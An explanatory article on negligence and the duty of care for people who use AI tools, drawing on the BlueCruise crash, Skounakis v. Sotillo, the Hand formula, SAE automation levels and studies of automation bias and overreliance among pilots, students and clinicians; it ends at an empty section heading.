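# Human attention limits, automation bias and the duty of care when using AI tools

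## What care the law asks of a person who uses an AI tool

A duty of care is a legal or professional obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. Drivers owe one to everybody else on the road and doctors owe one to their patients, even when an AI tool steers the car or suggests the treatment. But the driver now watches a system steer, and the doctor now checks a prescription that a program has proposed. Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has found that people are not very good at such watching and checking. Lawyers have not settled how much allowance courts should make for that.

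At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. Ford's BlueCruise system was steering and controlling the speed, in a mode that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. A Chevrolet ahead of the Ford changed lanes quickly and missed the Honda, but the Ford hit it without any braking or steering from the driver or the system, and the Honda's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). It found that the Ford's driver failed to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation system, and that the distraction stemmed from overreliance, meaning that the driver relied on the automation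 more than its reliability warranted. It also found that the system had been unable to detect and respond to the Honda, and that the Honda may have stopped there because its driver was impaired by alcohol. These safety findings do not determine who was legally at fault.

The doctor's case is older. Melissa Sotillo, a New Jersey physician, was treating Michelle Skounakis for weight loss and following a commercial software program that recommended medications. After almost six months the treatment had stopped working, and Sotillo prescribed Cytomel, a thyroid hormone. Skounakis had already received the appetite suppressant phendimetrazine. She died of a blocked coronary artery within fifteen days. Cytomel carries a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, against its use for weight loss. Skounakis's husband sued the doctor, her practice and the company behind the program.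 The trial court excluded his medical expert and then dismissed the case for lack of expert evidence. In Superior Court of New Jersey's *Skounakis v. Sotillo* (2018), the appeal judges allowed the expert's testimony and sent the case to trial. They did not find that Sotillo had been negligent, and their opinion sets no precedent.

### The elements of negligence

Both cases raise a claim in negligence, the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that deals with harm done through carelessness. The injured person has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by falling below the standard of care, and caused the harm through that breach. Drivers and treating doctors seldom dispute that they owed a duty, so most of the argument is about what the standard required.

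The law holds a driver to the conduct of a reasonable person in the same circumstances. The test is objective, so a driver whose honest best effort was poor has still fallen short. A jury hearing the San Antonio case would ask what a reasonable person would have done behind the wheel with BlueCruise engaged. Ford told owners in its manual to keep their eyes on the road at all times and that the system did not relieve them of their responsibility to drive carefully. Above 65 mph, however, the car's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because at high speed the sensors may mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind. The NTSB noted that this limit was not in the manual. A driver could fairly say that nobody had disclosed this weakness,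 but that is only a partial answer, because the instruction to watch the road made no exception for hazards that the system could handle.

The law expects doctors to take the care that a competent member of their profession would have taken. Jurors cannot judge that without help, so the claimant needs an expert. New Jersey also requires a sworn statement from a suitably licensed person that there is a reasonable probability that the care fell outside acceptable professional standards. The choice of profession, or branch of it, can matter a good deal. Sotillo specialised in obstetrics and gynaecology, but weight-loss management is not a recognised specialty, and both sides agreed that the court should hold her to the standard of a general practitioner.

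The husband's expert, the cardiologist Bruce Decter, criticised her on medical grounds. He said that she had not taken a full history or done a full physical examination, that she had prescribed weight-loss drugs although the patient's body mass index was below the 30 given in the consent form, and that she had not known of the black-box warning. The trial court had thought Decter unqualified to criticise the program because he was not a software expert. The Superior Court of New Jersey disagreed, because he only had to say whether the drugs suited this patient, and a practising doctor can do that without knowing how the program chose them. In *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?*, a lawyer's commentary on the ruling, Weiss (2018) wrote that courts would presumably hold that a doctor's duty to exercise proper medical judgment is nondelegable, meaning that she cannot pass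 it to a program. The appeal judges did not have to rule on that.

Causation has to be proved separately from carelessness. According to Decter, the two drugs together raised the patient's heart rate, which tore a small plaque in the left main coronary artery, and a clot then formed and closed the artery. When the alleged carelessness is a failure to check, the proof must also show that checking would have changed the outcome. If a doctor would have prescribed the drug even after reading the label, the failure to read it did not cause the death. The Chevrolet's escape on Interstate 10 is some evidence that an attentive driver could have avoided the Honda.

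### Negligence for the user, product liability for the tool

An injured stranger may prefer to blame the tool, and that is usually a different claim. A user's conduct falls under negligence and a defect in the tool falls under product liability, a division that Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, took as the starting point for the most direct treatment of the user's side. American courts recognise three kinds of defect:

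- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own blueprint, such as a soda bottle that explodes. The maker is strictly liable, which means liable without any proof of fault.
- A design defect lies in the blueprint. Some courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have made the product reasonably safe, others whether it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.
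- A failure to warn is a defect if the missing warning left the product unreasonably unsafe.

Ford's 65 mph limit could support a design claim over the limit itself, or a failure-to-warn claim because the manual doesn't mention it. Ford could seriously contest the design claim by pointing to the danger of false braking.

Selbst argued that product liability should not govern every claim involving an AI tool. If using the tool moved every claim to its manufacturer, a professional could escape a duty of care by buying a more advanced computer. We expect a doctor to understand her instruments well enough to use them carefully, and Selbst saw no reason to make an exception for AI tools.

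The boundary is less clear in actual lawsuits. Skounakis's husband sued the software company for negligence. Stein's *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* lists several suits over automated products, including *Umeda v. Tesla*, in which the claimants pleaded both negligence and strict product liability after a Tesla on Autopilot killed a pedestrian. Weiss doubted that a "standard of care" fits a program at all, because it is not obvious that a practising physician knows how accurate such a tool should be. He also raised a defence that would shift responsibility back towards the doctor. In almost every US state, a drug maker meets its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. A software company might claim the same protection if its program told the doctor to read the label.

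Strangers are also in a different position from users who hurt themselves. Stein examined assumption of risk, a defence that can defeat a claim by someone who knowingly and voluntarily took on a danger. The defence may work against an early adopter of a new driving system, but it has little force against someone in the Honda, who had no say in whether the car behind was steering itself.

### The Hand formula

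"Reasonable" still needs some content. The best-known attempt to supply it is the Hand formula, after the American judge Learned Hand. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies it to people who oversee AI. A person is negligent for leaving out a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm that it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Take some invented figures. Reading a drug's label costs two dollars of a doctor's time, leaving it unread leads to a grave injury once in 10,000 prescriptions, and the injury costs a million dollars. P × L is then 100 dollars, far more than two, and the doctor ought to read the label. With a program so reliable that an unread label led to injury only once in a million prescriptions, P × L would be one dollar and the formula would not require the check.

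The driver's burden is much harder to measure. One look at the road takes almost no effort, but a BlueCruise driver's duty is to stay attentive for the whole journey, including the miles on which nothing happens. For some tools, B may have no sensible value. Htin gives the example of a system that finds tumours from patterns in an image that no human eye can pick out. If a hospital asks a clinician to verify that output by looking, B "effectively approaches infinity", and either the formula no longer works or the clinician is not negligent under it.

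Fault-based theories of negligence reject the formula as the test. According to corrective justice, the most prominent of them, negligence is a wrong that one person does to another, and damages are how the wrongdoer puts it right. On this view, a driver cannot justify a stranger's death by showing that the burden of staying alert, added up over every journey, would have outweighed the lives saved. The economic camp can accept that reasoning because it is mainly interested in preventing accidents when the burden of doing so is reasonable. Importantly for users of AI tools, neither camp, as Selbst pointed out, would impose liability on a person who could not have prevented the harm by taking greater care. In practice, though, negligence law has pockets of strict liability where such a person is liable anyway.

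### What the person is supposed to be doing

Whether greater care was possible depends on the person's task, which varies widely between AI tools. Decision-support tools recommend, flag or rank, while a person makes the decision. Examples include Sotillo's weight-loss program and the alerts that warn doctors about drug interactions. A missing alert may be as dangerous as bad advice. Pursuit's *Who is at fault when medical software gets it wrong?* describes a doctor who prescribed a drug that the patient was already taking in a combination tablet. The tablet was in the patient's record and the doctor knew the rule against doubling up, but the software did not recognise the two as the same kind of medicine. No alert appeared, and the patient died of the double dose.

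In cars, the tool acts and the person supervises or waits. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), three of which matter here.

| SAE level | What the system does while engaged | What the person in the driver's seat must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout, and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it |
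| 3, conditional automation | Drives itself within set conditions | Stay available, and take over on request |
| 4, high automation | Drives itself within set conditions or a limited service area | Nothing: the system never requires a takeover |

Who counts as driving changes between Levels 2 and 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a plain-language handout on SAE's chart, says that people using a Level 2 feature are driving even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering, while at Level 3 they are not driving until they receive a request to take over. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, likewise describes the Level 2 driver as "fully responsible" for driving. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system whether or not the driver's hands are on the wheel.

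SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns roles by the design of the system, so a driver who stops monitoring the road is still the driver. Its levels of automation are engineering descriptions and do not settle liability, but they make it hard for a Level 2 driver to argue that the car was in charge.

### Selbst's dilemma

All of this assumes that people can do the task. Selbst asked in 2020 what should follow if they mostly cannot. His examples were the driver of a Level 3 car who crashes when the system hands back control, and the doctor who has seen so many needless alerts that she ignores an important one. He worried about the driver because people are bad at continually monitoring a situation they are not engaged in and then taking over. Under SAE's definitions, continual monitoring is the Level 2 driver's job, so the problem applies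 to the San Antonio crash at least as directly as to his Level 3 example.

This difficulty is separate from ignorance. Some users could not have known that the tool was wrong, because its errors look just like its successes. But Selbst's driver might have seen the danger if he had been able to keep his attention on the road long enough.

Courts could respond by demanding extraordinary attention. As Selbst read the research, it shows that staying alert takes unusual effort, not that it is impossible, and a court might treat that effort as a skill that anyone who uses such a car must have. Courts have a loose precedent in the rule for common carriers, such as railways, which traditionally owed their passengers the highest practicable degree of care. Selbst conceded that this rule is an outlier, and that even carriers did not have to take every conceivable precaution.

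The alternative is to put more weight on the word "reasonable". If psychology shows that the average person cannot do something, a court should not require it of the reasonable person, and failing to do it is not a breach of the duty of care.

Selbst thought that either approach was defensible and that each had drawbacks. Under the first, fewer people would use the technology, because they would be liable for lapses that most of them could not avoid. That is a loss if the tool prevents more injuries than it causes. Under the second, more injuries would go uncompensated. Anyone suing over the death of the Honda's driver would have a claim against only Ford, and would have to persuade a court that the cruise control was defective even though Ford had designed it to ignore stopped cars at that speed.

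## Automation bias: following wrong advice and missing what the tool does not flag

Selbst's dilemma starts from the claim that people are bad at certain tasks, so it matters which tasks these are and how bad people are at them. Automation bias, which researchers have studied since the early 1990s, is one such failure. It means relying on a tool's output, or on the lack of a warning from it, instead of looking for and weighing the other available evidence. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave an influential definition, applying the term to the errors people make when they treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", that is, as a mental shortcut.

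On this definition, a user shows automation bias only if there was other evidence to consult. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) treat this condition as part of the concept in their philosophical paper *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* A pilot who follows a navigation instruction may be biased if the flight instruments visibly contradict it, but not if nothing contradicts it. Policy papers can define the term more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which would include users who had no other evidence. The narrower definition is more useful for judging a user's care, because it makes no sense to blame someone for not checking a tool against evidence that did not exist.

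### Commission and omission errors

A commission error is acting on a tool's wrong advice despite available evidence against it. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine on the advice of an automated checklist, even though other cockpit indicators contradict it. A pathologist might correctly estimate the share of tumour cells in a sample, then replace that estimate with an AI tool's wrong figure.

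An omission error is failing to act because the tool gave no prompt, even though available evidence showed that action was needed. Suppose an aircraft on autopilot drifts from its altitude and no alert sounds, and the pilot does nothing even though the altimeter no longer matches the flight plan. The doctor who prescribed a double dose when the software raised no alert probably made the same kind of error, since the combination tablet was in the patient's record.

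### The cockpit experiments

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) compared two electronic checklists with the traditional paper one by having flight crews deal with an engine shutdown in a simulator. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and that 75% of them did so, compared with 25% of the pilots using a traditional checklist.

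Even without automated advice, 25% of pilots shut down the wrong engine, so the automation cannot account for all of the errors. Mosier and colleagues also compared crews working from a checklist with crews working from memory. They concluded that anything that makes the procedure more automatic, electronic or not, discourages crews from gathering information. This includes both a checklist that reports the state of the system and a habit of doing the steps from memory.

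For the 1998 paper, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and a fourth co-author tested pilots of "glass cockpits", where computer screens have replaced most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. The researchers held some pilots more accountable than others for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the same study as finding that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

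These results cast some doubt on the idea that liability makes users more careful, although being answerable to an experimenter is very different from being sued. The study also found that when pilots explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. This creates a problem of proof, because a pilot could honestly testify that the instruments had confirmed the computer's warning when they had not.

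### The laboratory studies

Real cockpits are so complicated that it can be hard to say what a pilot should have noticed. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five studies, describes experiments with students and much simpler tasks. In one study, 80 undergraduates flew eight simulated trials of just over eight minutes each on a desktop computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their symbol passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

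Skitka told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always right. Those instruments were on the same screen, so the students had no reason to believe the aid when the two disagreed. The table gives the average number of events the students handled correctly. For the unannounced events, any response counted as correct because it showed that the student had noticed the event.

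| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | not compared |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Unaided students noticed 97% of the six unannounced events, while aided students noticed only 59%. (Skitka gives 65% for the aided group in her discussion, which does not match her own average.) Aided students followed the aid's wrong instructions about two-thirds of the time. Only one student never followed them, and 23% always did.

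Over all 100 events in the experiment, the aided students did better than the unaided ones by about five events, because the aid helped them with far more events than it spoiled. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) nevertheless concluded that the unaided participants had outperformed the aided ones, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said the gap should cause alarm about the design of modern cockpits. These comments are fair if they refer only to the events that the aid missed. The experiment gives some support to the view that it is careless to stop reading the gauges, but not to use such an aid.

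Skitka then looked for ways to prevent the errors. She tested 144 students, some alone and some in two-person crews. She told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they must. She also required a third group to verify the instructions, and taught that group about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all participants saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

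Neither a second crew member nor the word on the screen made a difference. Students told to verify made an average of 3.31 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 for those who knew only that they could verify, but the difference was not statistically significant. Explaining the errors to students reduced the average to 2.59. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The study was small and tested students on a button-pressing task, but its results should worry any manufacturer that relies on a line in the manual telling users to check.

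### Saving effort or trusting too much

Researchers have two main explanations for these errors. The first is that people are "cognitive misers" who spend as little mental effort as they can, and following the tool takes less effort than looking for other evidence. If so, the errors should mostly disappear when the contrary evidence is in plain view, and users could make them without thinking especially highly of the tool. The second is overtrust, meaning that people believe the tool is more capable than it is. In that case, users should sometimes follow the tool even with the contrary evidence in front of them, and those who rate it most highly should do so most often.

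Skitka favoured the effort account, at least for her own results. Her aided students guessed on average that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so they did not think it was infallible. She also ran three studies in which nobody had to search for anything. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each with a stated reliability for the computer and for the gauges. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

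The average was 0.01, so the students showed no general preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. The averages were also close to zero in a story about a car with a possible oil problem (−0.01) and one about a nuclear reactor that might be overheating (0.04). Skitka concluded that the students in her simulator had failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and discounting the readings.

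This is weaker evidence against overtrust than it looks. Skitka told the students exactly how reliable each source was before every choice, so they had little room to overestimate the computer, whereas real users rarely have that information.

Skitka's reactor study also pointed to another possible cause of commission errors. In the simulator experiments, the aid usually recommended acting when the gauges indicated that no action was needed. When Skitka varied which source recommended a shutdown, students tended to follow that source, favouring the computer in one case (0.36) and the gauges in the other (−0.38). Some commission errors may therefore come from a readiness to act when in doubt and have little to do with machines.

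There is also evidence for overtrust, some of it in Skitka's own data. Students who believed that following the aid made them more accurate committed more errors of both kinds. So did students who felt they could off-load responsibility to it, and the correlation between that feeling and commission errors was 0.66, the strongest she reported. Off-loading responsibility could reflect trust, a wish to save effort, or both.

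Jovchevski and colleagues add evidence from other laboratories. In 2002, Dzindolet and colleagues found that most people initially expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes raised their trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. In 2024, Klingbeil and colleagues had people play a game in which they studied a partner's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate. Among players who judged it very likely that the partner would opt out, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% with advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. These players had already studied the partner's choices and formed a view, so reluctance to look at the evidence cannot explain why they changed their minds.

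Both accounts are probably right, for different situations. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, early work by Skitka's group found that when all the relevant data were easy to see, people who believed computers were superior were much more likely to follow wrong recommendations. When the data were harder to obtain, attention and effort mattered much more than belief. Putting the gauges beside the computer's advice should therefore help a user who is saving effort, but it may do little for one who believes computers are superior.

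Automation bias can also affect people who are not overworked. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found it in people who had a single task, such as looking for cancer in medical images or interpreting electrocardiograms, although early researchers had thought of it mainly as a problem of divided attention. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because several mechanisms can lead people to miss what an alerting system does not flag. They warn that employers who blame over-reliance alone tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all of the causes.

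### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues use the two explanations to divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In weak automation bias, the user follows the tool's advice, or assumes nothing is wrong because the tool flagged nothing, without consulting accessible evidence to the contrary. In strong automation bias, the user has paid attention to that evidence and still relies on the tool.

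Their example of the weak form is a 2017 experiment in which Lyell and colleagues had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong decision support increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no decision support. The researchers attributed the commission errors partly to students looking at less of the information that could have verified the advice.

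In a 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the expert abandoned their own assessment for a contradictory one from the AI tool. This improved accuracy in 29 cases. In the other 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates, wrong advice replaced a correct assessment. Time pressure did not make these harmful reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

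Jovchevski and colleagues link only the weak form of automation bias to negligence, because a user who never looked has neglected something. The information was accessible, the user's role included a duty to look, and the user ought to have known better. A user with strong automation bias did look, and may have thought about it for some time, but treated the tool's judgment as more authoritative than their own because it came from the tool. The researchers argue that this user still fails in a duty to exercise human judgment when the stakes are high, and also gives up some autonomy.

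This is a moral classification, and it would be a mistake to apply it directly in court. A doctor who reads a warning and prescribes the drug anyway, because the program recommended it, can fall as far below the standard of care as one who never read it. The distinction may matter more for causation. If the doctor never read the warning, the claimant has to show that reading it would have changed the decision, whereas if she read it and prescribed anyway, the claimant has to challenge the decision itself.

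It may also be hard to tell the two forms apart after an accident. The glass-cockpit pilots remembered evidence they had never seen, and a person can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that evidence is limited on whether people who make commission errors weigh the contrary information badly or hardly process it.

### Hard cases

A clinician who accepts a wrong result from a system that detects tumours no human eye can see does not show automation bias, because no contrary evidence was available, though using the system may still have been careless. The case is less clear when evidence exists but is hard to reach. Jovchevski and colleagues count information as accessible if a person with the right expertise, making their best mental effort, could recognise that it contradicts the tool, but not if obtaining it would place an unreasonable burden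 on the user. The San Antonio driver had accessible evidence once the Chevrolet had moved aside, because the stopped Honda was in the lane ahead.

Time pressure and workload commonly influence automation bias, so a busy user's error can still count as automation bias. But Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors that people make because someone has given them an unreasonable amount to do. They discuss reports that Israeli analysts in the Gaza war sometimes spent only seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender. They argue that if the analysts did not have enough time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not automation bias.

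That seems right, but it makes automation bias hard to use as evidence of negligence. To say that a hurried nurse showed automation bias, we must already have decided that it was reasonable to expect her to look. That is most of what a court would need to decide, so it can't use the psychological label to settle the question.

A user may also weigh the evidence and side with the tool. This can be rational when the tool reliably outperforms people at a task they cannot easily verify. Critics of the strong form say that Rosbach's experts may have been in roughly this position, since the study did not control for their confidence in their own estimates. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that confidence is irrelevant, and that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the tool's actual abilities warrant. They imagine a loan officer who hesitantly judges an applicant with an irregular income to be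 creditworthy, while an AI tool rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the tool's data underrepresent gig workers, but defers to it because it has usually been accurate. If the decision proves wrong, they would call it biased, because the officer had a specific reason to distrust the tool in this case.

The loan officer example is convincing because of what the officer knew beforehand. The outcome adds nothing, since sensible reliance on a good tool also sometimes goes wrong. For the same reason, one mistaken reversal by a pathologist proves little. The reversals in Rosbach's study are stronger evidence because together they made things worse somewhat more often than better, which suggests that the experts as a group were deferring too readily.

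Some users follow a tool's advice even though they don't trust it. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many doubted that risk-assessment tools could reliably predict a defendant's behaviour, but preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risk of the decision. Doctors in the United States face similar pressure from NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, because prescribing against its recommendations may get them flagged as overprescribers. Jovchevski and colleagues do not regard this as automation bias. These users are protecting themselves, and better information about the tool's accuracy would not change that.

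Finally, a user may accept advice unchecked when the tool is right. Mosier and Skitka defined automation bias by its errors, so this does not count, and neither do the 29 reversals in Rosbach's study that improved the estimate. But the user's behaviour can be identical to that of someone who accepts wrong advice. Skitka's students could have pressed the button without looking at the gauges on any of the 88 events that the aid got right, and their scores would only have benefited. A doctor can likewise go for years without opening a patient's record, and as long as the software catches every duplicate, there will be no injury to sue over.

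## Overreliance: how often people accept wrong AI advice

Whether that doctor trusts the software too much depends on how reliable the software is. Overreliance means relying on a tool more than its reliability in the case at hand warrants, and underreliance means relying on it less. Average accuracy isn't enough to judge this, because a tool can do well overall and badly on one kind of case. BlueCruise may handle moving traffic well, but a driver who counts on it to brake for a stationary car at 70 mph is overrelying on it.

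Underreliance can also harm people. A radiologist who dismisses an AI tool's correct warning of cancer may harm the patient as much as one who accepts a false all-clear.

### Two measures of reliance

Someone who rejected every suggestion would never accept a wrong one, but would also get nothing from the tool. A fair test therefore needs two figures: how often people accept right advice, and how often they reject wrong advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a version by Schemmer and colleagues that counts only the cases in which taking or refusing the advice could make the difference between a right and a wrong answer:

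- Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the tool was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the tool's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the tool was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

An ideal user would score 100% on both AI reliance and self-reliance. Someone who always copied the tool would score 100% on AI reliance and zero on self-reliance, and someone who always ignored it would do the reverse.

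In the experiment, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that searches medical texts and cites the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The table sorts their 736 decisions by whether CORA was right, using counts derived from the published results.

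| | Decisions | Physician right alone | Physician right after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

Physicians switched to correct advice in 110 of the 171 cases in which they had been wrong (64.3%). They kept their correct answer despite wrong advice in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). They did not defer blindly, but they still gave up a correct answer often, about a third of the time when CORA wrongly contradicted it.

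These figures also don't clearly show that the physicians relied on CORA too much. They ignored correct advice in 61 cases and gave in to wrong advice in 17. CORA was right on 87.5% of the decisions, so a physician who copied all its answers would have done better than the average physician who weighed them.

Physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations, so physicians who were already wavering may have been more inclined to see support in the passages. Still, the result is a problem for judging care by whether the user looked at the evidence, because these physicians had looked at the cited text and it seemed to confirm the error.

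### Trials of wrong advice

The best-known experiment is older and found a much larger effect. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

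Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the AI was simulated. Of its 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong, and few hospitals would knowingly buy a tool with that error rate. The accuracy figures also compare radiologists' performance after wrong advice with their performance after right advice, but a court would usually want to know how the radiologist would have done with no advice. The gap between the figures combines harm from the wrong suggestions with help from the right ones.

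*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a later, similar test with a language model. The 2025 randomized trial included 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

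Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with the unchanged ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. These averages include three cases in which both groups had the same good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in the other three cases was about twice as large as the averages suggest. Use of the model was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

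Some studies suggest that people are less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describe a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below baseline. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Some of the harm seems avoidable. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of 72 physicians, cues about the advice's likely accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points.

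### Agreeing with a wrong tool without being misled by it

A doctor can independently make the same mistake as an AI tool. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to measure how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of the 260 consultations, an AI assistant followed the conversation and displayed likely diagnoses in real time. In the other 120, it produced diagnoses but did not show them to the doctor.

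Doctors gave a diagnosis that matched the assistant's wrong main suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) when they could see the suggestion, and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) when it was hidden. After adjustment, the gap was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 37, so seeing the wrong suggestion may have made no difference.

Going by the hidden-suggestion rate, the doctors might have made about 20 of those 29 diagnoses anyway. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, all 29 could easily have been attributed to overreliance. A claimant in a negligence case who shows that the doctor and the software made the same error has therefore not yet shown that the software caused the doctor's error.

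Doctors did better overall with the assistant. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. But on the easiest quarter of cases, they did about eight points worse with it. The study used deliberately difficult cases and did not let doctors consult anything else, which probably exaggerated the assistant's benefit. At least one author is also affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

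In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report what looks like a much bigger effect. They asked 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital to each diagnose five cases of rare blood disease, first alone, then with ten diagnoses suggested by ChatGPT-o1, and then with the model's reasoning as well. When the model's list left out the right diagnosis, the odds that a physician's answer would stay the same or get worse were about 46 times higher. Showing physicians the model's reasoning did not help.

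That figure is weaker evidence of overreliance than it appears. A list without the right diagnosis can hardly improve a physician's answer, and the researchers counted unchanged answers together with worse ones. The confidence interval also runs from 6 to more than 5,800. The study does show that physicians did not benefit from the model when it was wrong, and that some gave worse answers because of it.

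### Errors that are easy or hard to see

How often people accept wrong advice also depends on what is wrong with it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) was by far the largest of these experiments, with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that was correct "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure really was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and scored only the last seven, four of which were wrong.

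They called accepting a wrong suggestion undercorrection and rejecting a right one overcorrection. The workers didn't give an answer before seeing the suggestion, so these rates include cases they would have got wrong alone.

Workers caught 82% of the wrong suggestions that contained a slip such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those that gave a real figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. The evidence needed to catch each kind of error was accessible in a sense, but the three kinds of miss don't seem equally careless.

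The workers' attitudes to AI mattered more than their age or sex. Those who liked AI accepted more wrong suggestions. Sceptics rejected more correct ones but were more accurate overall, partly because most of the scored suggestions were wrong. With a tool that was right 95% of the time, the same distrust could easily have caused more errors than it prevented.

Some workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong, so their accuracy did not fall. This fits the view that people are cognitive misers, who avoid mental effort when they can. Employers risk the same effect if their software makes disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference, but it was only 75 pence.

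### Experience and time pressure

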